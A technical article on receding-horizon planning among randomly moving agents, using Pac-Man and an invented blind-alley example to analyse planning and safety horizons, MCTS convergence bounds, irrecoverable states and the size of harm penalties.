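# Receding-horizon planning among stochastic agents: horizon length, safety guarantees and computational cost

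## Planning a few steps ahead among agents that move at random

Receding-horizon planning is a way to choose actions when the whole future is too large to work out. A controller finds the best plan over a fixed number of steps, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from the resulting state. Engineers usually call this model predictive control. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Advice*, Chakraborty's doctoral thesis, dates its use in industrial process control to the 1980s. It is still used in robotics. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) uses it to steer a robot that pushes blocks across a table.

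Receding-horizon planning is less reliable when other agents share the space and move unpredictably, as pedestrians, factory workers and other drivers do. A plan that works if they make their most likely moves can fail if one of them does something unlikely. A danger just past the last step of the plan also does not affect the choice of action, however serious it is.

### Pac-Man as a Markov decision process

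The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, define it by five ingredients:

- a finite set of states *S*;
- a finite set of actions *A*;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
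- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*;
- a terminal reward *R*<sub>T</sub>(*s*), which scores the state in which a plan of limited length stops.

The word "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action.

The video game Pac-Man fits this model well, and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used it as their test case. Pac-Man moves through a walled grid eating food pills and loses on contact with a ghost. Each step costs 1 point, each pill earns 10, and winning or losing the game adds or subtracts 500. The actions are Pac-Man's own moves. The ghosts' moves are the random transitions: Pac-Man steps left, and the next state depends on where four ghosts happen to go. Some of the ghosts choose uniformly among their legal moves. Others take the move that brings them closest to Pac-Man with probability 0.9 and wander otherwise. Both kinds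 count as random in the sense that matters here, because their probabilities are fixed once the state is known. (A ghost cannot reverse its direction, so the state has to include each ghost's last move as well as its position. Without that detail the model would not be Markov.)

A policy, sometimes called a strategy, is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every situation the agent may meet. Because the ghosts move at random, the same policy can produce many different games. Its expected reward is the average total reward over these games, each weighted by its probability.

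Harm means entering a state that the designer has marked as forbidden, such as a collision. It is defined separately from the score because a planner that maximises its average score will accept some risk of harm for enough reward. In Pac-Man, the 500-point penalty discourages contact with ghosts, but such a planner will still accept a small chance of contact to reach enough food. Marking a state as forbidden rules out that trade, and we can ask whether the agent might enter the state, or how probable that is, without reference to the score.

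In principle there is an exact way to find the best policy. Write *V*<sub>n</sub>(*s*) for the highest expected reward obtainable from state *s* in *n* steps. With no steps left, *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) is just the terminal reward. Every longer horizon follows from the one before it:

*V*<sub>n+1</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>a</sub> [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ<sub>s′</sub> *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*<sub>n</sub>(*s*′) ]

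The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of a state is that of its best action. Value iteration has to apply this rule to every state in every round. A small Pac-Man grid of 9 by 21 cells has about 10<sup>16</sup> reachable states, so storing one byte per state would take ten petabytes. The 25 pills account for much of that number, since each may be present or eaten, which gives up to 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) combinations before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. The classic 27-by-28 grid has about 10<sup>23</sup> states. Bellman called this difficulty the curse of dimensionality.

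### The receding-horizon loop

The solution is to compute an action only for the agent's current state instead of solving the game in advance. With a planning horizon of *H* steps, the agent repeats the following loop.

1. Observe the present state *s*.
2. Consider what can happen over the next *H* steps: the agent's possible actions, and the other agents' possible moves after each of them.
3. Find the plan with the highest expected reward over those *H* steps, including the terminal reward of the state in which it stops.
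4. Carry out the first action of that plan and discard the rest.
5. Let the other agents move, observe the new state *s*′, and return to step 1.

After each move, the planner again considers the next *H* steps, so the horizon stays the same length and recedes as the agent advances. *H* can be much shorter than the game. In the experiments of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, the planner considered ten steps at a time in games that could last 300.

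The planner discards most of its plan after each action because the ghosts have moved. When it made the plan, it had to average over everything they might do, and now it can observe what they did. Robots also replan to correct for errors in their models. Gao and colleagues plan with a learned model that predicts the effects of actions from camera images, and the robot's real motion drifts away from the prediction. Their system starts every round from a new observation and keeps nothing of the previous search, so that the model's errors do not build up. Robot planners often carry out several actions before observing again. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which applies the loop to a robot arm that picks up and places objects, allows any number of steps up to the full horizon. The drawback among moving agents is that the robot acts on old information during those steps.

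The terminal reward in step 3 represents everything that happens after step *H*. Without it, two ten-step plans in Pac-Man may earn the same score even though one ends beside the last pill and the other between two ghosts. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used a rule of thumb that gave higher terminal rewards to states nearer the food and further from the ghosts. Its usefulness depends on how well the designer guesses what happens next.

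Step 2 amounts to building a look-ahead tree of all sequences of the planner's actions and other agents' moves that can follow the present state, up to a given depth. Chakraborty gives a small example in which an agent is either moving or fallen. A moving agent can walk, which is safe and gives a reward of 1, or run, which gives a reward of 2 but ends in a fall with probability 0.3. A fallen agent can only try to stand up, which gives a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.7. Starting from "moving", the tree of depth two has eight endpoints, and the planner works backwards from these. With one step left, a moving agent does best to run (value 2) and a fallen one has to try to stand (value −1). With two steps left, walking is therefore worth 1 + 2 = 3 and running is worth 2 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.1, so the planner chooses to run. If the agent then falls, the next round of planning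 starts from "fallen".

Eight endpoints are manageable, but the number grows exponentially with depth. In Pac-Man, a ghost at a crossing can move in up to three directions, so with four ghosts a single action can lead to 81 states, each of which branches again. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, still name this growth as a main obstacle to planning within the time available for a decision.

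Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) handles this growth by exploring only part of the tree, concentrating on actions that have done well so far. It repeats one cycle until it reaches a limit on time or iterations. In the selection phase it descends from the present state through the part of the tree already in memory, choosing the agent's actions by a score and drawing the other agents' moves at random from the model. The most common score is the action's average reward so far plus a bonus, *C*√(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* counts the visits to this point of the tree, *n* counts how often the search has tried the action there, and *C* is a constant. The bonus is large for rarely tried actions, so the search occasionally retries even an action that began badly. When the descent reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the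 method, counts as a separate phase called expansion. In the simulation phase the algorithm estimates the new point's value by one or more rollouts, which are simulated continuations, usually with actions picked at random. Back-propagation then uses the result to update the average at every point along the path just taken. When the search ends, the agent takes the action with the best average at the root.

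Given enough iterations, the search converges on the right answer to the *H*-step problem. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues state that after *n* iterations the expected estimate at the root is within order (ln *n*)/*n* of the true *H*-step value, and that the probability of choosing a wrong first action tends to zero. Their argument extends a 2006 proof by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for MDPs* that the 2006 proof wrongly treats certain random quantities as independent. Shah and Xie (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, repaired the result by replacing the logarithm in the bonus with a polynomial term. Their repair covered actions whose outcomes are certain, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) mentions a later extension to actions with random outcomes.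 The more important limit for the planner's user is that the search converges to the best action for the next *H* steps, so no number of iterations will account for an event at step *H* + 1.

### Why a system may have two horizons

The planning horizon *H* is the number of future steps over which the planner adds up expected reward. Many systems also have a safety horizon *h*, the number of future steps for which they rule out harm or limit its probability. The safety horizon is often shorter, as in the Pac-Man experiments, where *H* was 10 and *h* was 3.

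The difference arises mainly from the amount of computation required. Leaving out a rare ghost move usually changes an estimate of expected reward only a little, but a safety guarantee has to cover every move because the omitted one may be fatal. Chakraborty gives the typical example of asking whether Pac-Man, if he goes north now, can be sure of staying safe for the next eight steps, whatever legal moves the ghosts make. Answering yes requires finding a safe response to every possible ghost move, then to every move that may follow, and so on to the eighth step. Sampling a few hundred continuations can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists.

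Uncertainty is another reason to keep the horizon short, and faster computers would not remove it. *SERoCS* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes a control system for factory robots that work next to people. Predictions of a person's position become less certain with each step ahead, so a robot that had to avoid every place its co-worker might have reached some seconds from now would become extremely cautious. But a robot that plans only a short way ahead easily gets stuck in a position from which no small move looks like an improvement. The system therefore runs two controllers in parallel, a long-term planner that pursues efficiency and ignores the uncertainty in the predictions, and a short-term safety controller that takes the uncertainty into account, recomputes much more often, and can overrule the plan.

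The method of analysis may also limit the useful length of the horizon. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022), which uses the term "safety horizon" for the same idea, reports that its safety analysis became so imprecise at very long horizons that violations rose again on some tasks. This finding depends on how that system approximates the future and may not hold for an exact method.

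The separate safety horizon is still in use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield with its own horizon, *h*. The shield is a component that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe.

Control engineers use a similar cut-off that is easy to confuse with a safety horizon. They model the uncertain future as a tree of scenarios and, to keep the tree small, let it branch only up to an early stage called the "robust horizon". After that, each scenario continues with its uncertain quantities held constant. *Stability Properties of the Adaptive Horizon Multi-Stage MPC* (2023) gives an example with a robust horizon of two steps, which produces nine scenarios however long the prediction is. *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (2022) applies the same method to a car among other road users and calls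 the cut-off the "branching horizon". Such a planner may check for collisions up to the end of its plan, but past the cut-off it assumes that no other driver changes behaviour again. The check therefore supports a weaker conclusion than a guarantee over the same number of steps.

### The blind alley

Pac-Man is too large to work through by hand. The blind alley, a much smaller invented example, shows the exact effect of both horizons.

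An agent at a junction can either circle a loop or enter an alley. The loop takes one step, gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent safely to the junction. The alley gives a reward of 2 on each of the first six steps, including the step that enters it, and the agent cannot turn back. The seventh step leads to the exit. If a wandering ghost has blocked the exit, which happens with probability *q*, the agent loses 100 and the run ends. Otherwise, the agent gets a reward of 0 for that step and returns to the junction, where it can choose again.

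| Position | Action | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Circle the loop | Junction | 1 |
| Junction | Enter the alley | 1 step into the alley | 2 |
| 1 to 5 steps into the alley | Go on (no other choice) | One step further in | 2 |
| 6 steps into the alley | Go on (no other choice) | With probability *q*: exit blocked, run ends | −100 |
| | | With probability 1 − *q*: junction | 0 |

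The only harm in the example is meeting the ghost at the exit. The agent cannot see the ghost from the junction or from inside the alley, and *q* is the same on every trip, regardless of earlier trips. In the basic version, the planner knows all of these rules, including the value of *q*. There is no terminal reward, so a plan of *H* steps counts only the rewards from those steps.

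## How far the planner looks: what more steps buy and what they cost

A longer planning horizon accounts for more of the first action's consequences, but each extra step multiplies the computation. That increase is easy to calculate, but the benefit of looking further depends on the problem. The guarantees that hold for every problem are weak at the horizons planners use in practice.

*H* counts steps, so the time it covers also depends on the length of each step. Ten half-second steps cover five seconds of traffic, while ten steps of a tenth of a second cover only one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore distinguishes adding steps of the same length, which lets the controller see further ahead, from dividing the same period into shorter steps, which only makes the plan finer.

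### A bound on the loss

Most results on the benefit of a longer horizon use discounting. Discounting multiplies a reward *t* steps from now by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This keeps the total reward over an infinite future finite. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one.

Suppose that the largest and smallest possible rewards for a single step differ by *R*, and that the planner always finds the best *H*-step plan, with no terminal reward. From any starting state, the expected loss against the best possible policy is then at most

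γ<sup>*H*</sup> · *R* / (1 − γ)

For the proof, we can assume that rewards run from 0 to *R*, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank. *V*<sub>H</sub>(*s*) denotes the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from *s* in *H* steps.

1. The best policy earns at most *V*<sub>H</sub>(*s*) in its first *H* steps. Everything after that is worth at most γ<sup>*H*</sup>(*R* + γ*R* + γ²*R* + …), which equals γ<sup>*H*</sup>*R*/(1 − γ).
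2. The replanning agent earns at least *V*<sub>H</sub>(*s*). After the first action its old plan has *H* − 1 steps left, but the agent now makes a new plan of *H* steps. Since no reward is negative, the extra step cannot hurt, and the new plan is worth at least as much as the rest of the old one. The same holds at every later replanning, so the agent's expected total never falls short of the value of its first plan.
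3. The difference between the two totals is therefore at most γ<sup>*H*</sup>*R*/(1 − γ).

Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre (1990), in *Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes*, proved bounds for a much wider class of problems, including some whose rules change over time. They gave conditions under which the loss shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows, uniformly over starting states. Chang and Marcus (2001), in *Markov Games*, proved a similar bound for two opponents who both plan *H* steps ahead. It has the same factor γ<sup>*H*</sup> but is (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) times as large, or 101 times at γ = 0.99.

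In Pac-Man, the bound guarantees little at short horizons. Losing subtracts 500 points and winning adds 500, so the rewards for a single step span about 1,000. If we add a discount factor of 0.99, the values of any two policies can differ by at most 1,000/0.01 = 100,000 points. At *H* = 10 the bound is about 90,000, only a tenth below that maximum. It is still about 36,600 at *H* = 100, and it falls below 1 point only at *H* = 1,146. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would fall below 1 point at *H* = 88, but only because a reward 50 steps ahead would then count for half a per cent of its value.

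Most of the difficulty comes from the large rewards for winning and losing. Without them, the rewards would span 10 points and the bound would fall below 1 at *H* = 688. Every hundredfold increase in *R* adds 458 steps to the required horizon. A designer who raises the penalty for harm to make the agent more careful therefore weakens the guarantee at a given horizon.

The bound also gives no useful information about safety. The permitted loss of 90,000 points is 180 times the penalty for meeting a ghost, so an agent that walked into a ghost as soon as it could would still satisfy the bound. Even a permitted loss of 1 point would allow an extra 0.2% chance of an immediate collision. The loss is also measured against the policy that earns the most points, which may itself carry some risk of harm.

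A good terminal reward, which estimates the value of everything after the cut-off, can help more than many extra steps. According to *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (Tran, Mai and colleagues, 2026), stopping after *H* steps puts the value of a first action off by at most γ<sup>*H*</sup> times the largest error in that estimate. If the estimate were perfect, planning one step ahead would be enough. At γ = 0.99, halving its largest error tightens the bound as much as adding 69 steps. But a good estimate is hard to find, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* cautions that an arbitrary terminal weight cannot replace a correct long-term model.

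### Long-run averages

Discounting is a poor fit for an agent that has to perform well indefinitely. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues instead aim for the highest average reward per step over an endless run, in which the game restarts after every win or loss. They rely on a theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs that, for any tolerance ε, there is an *N* such that planning *N* or more steps ahead achieves a long-run average within ε of the best.

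The theorem requires a "strongly aperiodic" MDP, in which every action has some chance of leaving the state unchanged. This excludes systems that alternate in a fixed cycle. For example, if rewards alternate between 0 and 2 whatever the agent does, the average is 1, but each extra step of planning adds either 0 or 2 to the total, so the increase never converges. A simple transformation makes any MDP strongly aperiodic without changing the best average reward or the policies that achieve it.

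The more serious limitation is that the theorem proves *N* exists but doesn't give its size. The theorem would hold whether the blind alley was six steps long or six thousand, but *N* would be very different.

To get a rate of improvement, we need stronger assumptions. Chang and Marcus assume that the system can get from any state to any other, whatever the players do. An "ergodicity coefficient", which measures how slowly the effect of the starting state fades, then replaces γ. *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* similarly finds that, in MDPs whose rules change over time, the loss at any fixed horizon tends to zero as the agent's control over the future weakens. An agent has little reason to look far ahead if its present choice soon stops mattering. But the assumption that every state remains reachable excludes permanent harm, such as a fatal collision,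 which is a state the agent cannot leave.

### Counting the look-ahead tree

Pac-Man has up to four actions at a crossing, each with up to 81 possible results. That makes up to 4 × 81 = 324 branches per step and up to 324<sup>*H*</sup> paths of *H* steps.

| Steps | Paths (at most) | Time at a billion paths per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | Less than a microsecond |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 0.03 seconds |
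| 4 | 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 hour |
| 6 | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 days |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 400 million years |

The real tree is smaller because walls block some of Pac-Man's moves, and a ghost in a corridor cannot reverse, so it has only one possible move. The tree still grows exponentially with the horizon. Where all 324 branches are open, a computer 324 times as fast could look only one step further in the same time.

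Control engineers sometimes reduce computation by setting a "control horizon", after which the plan no longer chooses each action separately. Suppose Pac-Man chose freely for three steps and then repeated the last action for seven. The ten-step tree would shrink by a factor of 4<sup>7</sup>, or about 16,000, but would still have 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> paths, because most of the branching comes from the ghosts.

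Merging repeated states helps more. Going left and then up often leads to the same cell as going up and then left, but a tree stores the two results separately. Tran and colleagues merge equal states at the same depth, so the number of entries cannot exceed the number of states times *H* + 1. For the small Pac-Man grid and ten steps, this limit is about 10<sup>17</sup>. They store equal states at different depths separately, because a state with eight steps left to plan generally has a different value from the same state with two.

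### Sampling removes the states but keeps the depth

A planner can estimate the average value of an action by sampling its outcomes. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) gives an algorithm that does this with a performance guarantee. It needs only a simulator that, given a state and an action, returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. From the current state, the algorithm calls the simulator *C* times for each of the *k* actions, then does the same from every state it has drawn, down to depth *H*. It values the states at depth *H* at zero and works backwards, averaging over each action's samples and taking the best action at each state.

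The running time is of order (*kC*)<sup>*H*</sup> and does not depend on the number of states. With ten samples per action, the 324 branches per step in Pac-Man become 40. Six more ghosts would raise the number of possible outcomes per action from 81 to 59,049, but the sampled tree would stay the same size. Small samples estimate the average outcome well even though they describe the range badly, and the planner needs only the average to maximise expected reward. They are much less suitable for finding dangers. If one of 81 equally likely outcomes is fatal, ten samples miss it 88% of the time.

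The running time still has *H* as an exponent, so the guarantee requires an enormous amount of computation. With four actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 points. To come within 1 point of the best policy, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues require a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action, or around 10<sup>897</sup> simulator calls in total. They also describe a scheme that samples less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. This reduces the running time to its square root, which is still about 10<sup>448</sup> calls in this example.

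Kearns and colleagues proved that no planner that has only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in the number of simulator calls as the horizon *H* increases. Suppose every state in a tree of depth *H* offers two actions, and exactly one of the 2<sup>*H*</sup> endpoints, chosen at random, carries a reward. If no earlier state indicates which one, any planner that reliably finds the reward must make on the order of 2<sup>*H*</sup> calls. A planner can do better only by using further knowledge of the problem, such as a good terminal estimate or the layout of a maze.

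### How quickly tree search converges

MCTS uses the rewards it has already seen to guide its search. In the theorem of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, the error of order (ln *n*)/*n* applies to the average estimate over many searches, and a single search can be further off. The loss from stopping at step *H* adds to this error.

The proof also has a weak point, because it relies on the flawed 2006 argument. UCT, the standard version of MCTS, takes its logarithmic bonus from the problem of choosing among slot machines with fixed odds. In a tree the odds keep changing, because an action's estimated value depends on the choices the search makes further down, and those improve as the search continues. Early averages can therefore be misleading for much longer than the logarithmic bonus allows for.

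The polynomial bonus of Shah, Xie and Xu grows with the fourth root of the number of visits instead of the square root of the logarithm of that number. After a million visits, the fourth root is about 32 and the square root of the logarithm is about 4, so the search returns to unpromising actions much more often. They proved that the error then falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of iterations, apart from a remainder due to errors in the values at the end of the tree. Excluding that remainder, reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many iterations.

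Later work extended the guarantee to problems closer to planning among other agents. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, by Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), covers actions with random outcomes. Users who can estimate the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions can use its result to calculate how many simulations give a nearly optimal answer with a chosen probability. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues note that the result assumes fixed transition probabilities, which may not hold where people are involved. Tran and colleagues proved the 1/√*n* rate for a search that merges states, and *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) applies the same correction to agents that cannot observe the full state.

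These rates hold for a fixed horizon, and they leave out a constant that may grow enormously with depth. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first presented in 2007) demonstrates this with a chain of *D* decisions, where the agent can stop or continue at each one. Stopping at once gives a reward of (*D* − 1)/*D*, stopping one step later gives (*D* − 2)/*D*, and so on down towards zero. Only an agent that continues all *D* times receives the full reward of 1.

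In the early simulations, stopping later always yields less reward than stopping earlier, so continuing looks like a mistake. The search finds the reward at the end only if it chooses "continue" at every point in a single simulation, despite these results. With the logarithmic bonus, the number of visits required at each point grows exponentially with the number required at the next, so the total is a tower of exponentials.

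Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the proof and confirmed the effect. For a chain of 20 decisions, their formulas give more than *e* to the power 10<sup>14</sup> simulations for UCT. They also analysed the search rule of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which has a polynomial bonus, on the assumption that the program's neural network has no initial preference between the two actions. That rule needs at least 2<sup>256</sup> simulations, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. Trying every sequence of 20 actions would take about a million. (The worked examples printed in the paper are larger, apparently because they use natural logarithms where the formulas call for base 2.)

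The chain is a worst case, built so that early rewards mislead the search. In Pac-Man, nearby food is usually a fair guide to a good route. Coquelin and Munos also proposed safer search rules, but without further assumptions the bound on their loss still grows exponentially with depth, consistent with the limit Kearns and colleagues had found. Their preferred algorithm avoids much of the search by assuming that endpoints in the same branch have similar values. That assumption fails when a single step separates a safe path from a collision.

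### When a short horizon is nearly optimal

Receding-horizon controllers often do far better in practice than the general bound guarantees. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a controller with a well-chosen horizon, terminal cost and constraints often performs almost exactly as well as one with an infinite horizon.

One explanation is that many systems have a best operating regime that does not depend on where they start. A driver on a long journey joins the motorway soon after setting out and leaves it near the destination, and a longer trip mostly adds motorway driving. Control theorists call this the turnpike property. If all sufficiently long plans start by heading for the same regime, a planner that looks a moderate distance ahead will choose nearly the same first action as one that looks much further.

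In *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC*, Schießl, Selder and colleagues (2026) extended this reasoning to systems with random disturbances. Such a system never comes to rest, so its "motorway" is a steady pattern of random variation. They assumed a form of dissipativity, which roughly means that performance suffers for as long as the system operates away from this pattern. Under this assumption, they proved that a receding-horizon controller stays close to the pattern and that its performance is nearly optimal, both on average and in total over a finite run. The result needs no terminal conditions, and the controller only has to measure the present state.

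More precise results exist for simpler systems. In *Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Lü, Ma and Zuazua (2025) studied controllers that steer noisy systems towards a target state. The controller plans with a linear model and penalises the squares of the deviation from the target and the control effort. As the horizon lengthens, the planning solution approaches the infinite-horizon solution exponentially fast. For strongly nonlinear systems, the stability guarantee holds only near the target, and only if the controller plans sufficiently far beyond its next measurement.

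A short horizon can also be sufficient when a system has many separate components. *Model predictive control is almost optimal for restless bandits* (Gast and Narasimha, 2024) studies *N* components that change at random whether or not the controller attends to them, like machines that wear out while a repair crew can visit only a few. The controller repeatedly solves a simplified problem over a limited horizon. Its loss against the best long-run average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, and exponentially in *N* if the system also satisfies a local stability condition. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) studies components that differ from one another. With thousands of machines, the random differences largely cancel out. They don't with only four ghosts, any one of which can end the game.

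These results do not show that a short horizon is safe. Lü and colleagues place no constraints on the system, and Schießl and colleagues limit the controls but not the states, so neither problem contains a forbidden state. The turnpike argument also requires that the system can return to its normal regime after a disturbance, and an agent cannot do that after a fatal collision.

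## Dangers that lie beyond the planning horizon

Harm can become unavoidable long before it occurs. If it occurs later than step *H*, the planner cannot tell a state in which harm is already unavoidable from a safe one, and by the time the harm falls within the horizon, no action can prevent it. The longest delay between harm becoming unavoidable and occurring therefore determines how far ahead a planner must look to recognise every fatal mistake in time.

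### Irrecoverable states and the detection horizon

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates such dangers with two cars approaching a pedestrian. The first car has not hit anyone, but it is so close and so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The second still has room to stop. The paper calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a safety violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. The designer only has to list the violations. Listing the irrecoverable states as well would require knowing how the system moves.

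They then assume that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within *H*\* steps, whatever the agent does. This limit on the delay is the detection horizon. For the car, it is at most the time needed to brake to a standstill. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps of a tenth of a second. Other systems have much longer delays. A robot with too little battery to return to its charger may drive for another hour, or 3,600 steps of one second.

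A planner in a safe state needs a horizon of *H*\* + 1 steps, one for the action that enters the irrecoverable state and up to *H*\* more for the harm to occur. A planner with that horizon and an exact model can recognise every fatal action before taking it.

These definitions suit systems without randomness. When agents move unpredictably, harm is often possible but not certain, so the designer has to decide how much risk makes a state irrecoverable. The strict option is to call a state irrecoverable if no policy can reduce the risk to zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) draws the same line with its "viability kernel", the set of states from which some policy avoids failure with probability 1. By this standard, every position in the blind alley is irrecoverable, even if the ghost blocks the exit only once in a million trips. On a street where a pedestrian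 might step off the kerb at any moment, almost any moving car would be in an irrecoverable state.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues suggest a softer version, in which a state is "*p*-irrecoverable" if the probability of ever coming to harm is at least *p* even under the best policy. With *p* = 0.1, the alley is irrecoverable if the exit is blocked 30% of the time but acceptable if it is blocked 1% of the time.

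Randomness can also make the delay before harm unbounded. Suppose a damaged part has a 1% chance of failing at each step and the agent cannot repair it. The part is certain to fail eventually, but no finite horizon covers every possible failure time. A ten-step planner calculates a 9.6% risk of failure, and a hundred-step planner calculates 63%. The blind alley is simpler because harm can occur only six steps after the agent enters. Its detection horizon is 6, so a planner at the junction needs to look seven steps ahead.

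### The blind alley at every horizon

The agent earns 1 point per step in the loop. In the alley, it earns 2 points on each of the first six steps. On the seventh, with probability *q*, it loses 100 points and the run ends; otherwise it earns nothing.

With a horizon of six steps or fewer, entering the alley is worth 2*H* points, while the best plan that begins with the loop is worth 2*H* − 1. The planner therefore enters the alley every time it returns to the junction. Neither *q* nor the size of the penalty affects this choice. If *q* is 0.3, the agent survives ten entries with probability 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.028.

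Once *H* reaches 7, with *q* = 0.3, entering is worth 12 − 30 = −18 points, while circling once and then entering is worth 1 + 12 = 13, so the planner circles. It also circles at every longer horizon, because a full trip loses 18 points on average and seven circuits earn 7. The agent therefore never enters the alley when *H* is 7 or more.

At *H* = 7, the best plan is to circle once and then spend the remaining six steps in the alley, ending just short of the exit. The agent never reaches the alley part of the plan, because it replans after the first step and the best plan again begins with a circuit.

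When the danger is rarer, a longer horizon can make the agent less safe. The table gives the values for *q* = 0.01, calculated using the rule for *V*<sub>n</sub>.

| *H* | Best plan that starts with the loop | Best plan that starts with the alley | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 12 | Alley |
| 7 | 13 | 11 | Loop |
| 8 | 14 | 12.98 | Loop |
| 9 | 15 | 14.96 | Loop |
| 10 | 16 | 16.94 | Alley |
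| 13 | 21.90 | 22.88 | Alley |
| 14 | 23.88 | 23.87 | Loop |

At *H* = 10, the plan has room for a whole trip, worth 12 − 1 = 11 points on average, and three more steps in the alley afterwards. The planner includes the danger in its calculation and chooses the trip anyway. An agent that makes the trip 100 times survives with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37.

At *H* = 14 the agent stays out again, but staying out scores only a hundredth of a point more than entering at once. Fourteen steps allow a full trip, six profitable steps in the alley and one spare step for the loop. Taking the spare step before entering is slightly better than taking it after leaving, since the agent may not survive the exit. Every new plan also has 14 steps, including a spare one, so the agent keeps putting off entry and circles forever. It stays out for the same reason at *H* = 15 and 16, enters at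 17 to 20, stays out at 21 to 23, and so on.

An agent that dies loses 100 points and everything it would have earned later. The ten-step planner ignores most of this loss because its plan covers only three steps beyond the exit. After the expected penalty is subtracted, a trip earns 4 points more than seven circuits, but it also carries a 1% chance of losing all later reward. That risk outweighs the 4 points only if the later reward exceeds 400 points. The planner still enters at *H* = 314 and never enters at longer horizons, although a seven-step plan is long enough to include the danger itself.

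Staying out is better in the long run. On average, an agent that always enters lasts 700 steps and earns 1,100 points, including the final penalty. An agent that circles earns as much in 1,100 steps and can continue indefinitely.

Raising the penalty solves the problem with less computation than planning 315 steps ahead. With a penalty of 500 points, a 1% risk cancels a trip's 5-point advantage over seven circuits, so the agent stays out at any horizon of seven steps or more.

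Another remedy is to rank actions by their conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of their average outcome, as *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does. CVaR is the average over a chosen share of outcomes, taken from the worst up. In the worst 5% of trips through the alley, one in five ends with −88 points and the rest with 12, so the CVaR is −8. Seven circuits of the loop always earn 7 points, so the loop ranks higher.

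Standard MCTS cannot make this comparison because it stores only the average result of each action. Trinh and colleagues store the distribution of results instead. They tested two such algorithms on five problems with a tempting but risky option, such as a short path along a windy cliff. Standard MCTS repeatedly chose options with good averages and rare disasters. The new algorithms had fewer disasters, while the standard ones remained competitive on average reward. The new method still depends on the horizon. In the alley with *H* = 6, the worst 5% of simulated outcomes are as good as the rest.

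### How large the penalty must be

Thomas and colleagues calculated a penalty that makes every fatal action unattractive, for systems without randomness. In their model, an agent that commits a violation stays in the forbidden state for ever and pays *C* at each step. Ordinary rewards lie between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>, and γ is the discount factor. The penalty is sufficient if

*C* > (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) / γ<sup>*H*\*</sup> − *r*<sub>max</sub>

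The proof compares the best case after a fatal action with the worst case after a safe one.

1. After a fatal action, the agent earns at most *r*<sub>max</sub> for *H*\* steps and then pays *C* for ever. Its discounted total is at most [*r*<sub>max</sub>(1 − γ<sup>*H*\*</sup>) − *C*γ<sup>*H*\*</sup>] / (1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations for ever, so it earns at least *r*<sub>min</sub> / (1 − γ).
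3. Requiring the first total to be smaller than the second gives the condition on *C*.

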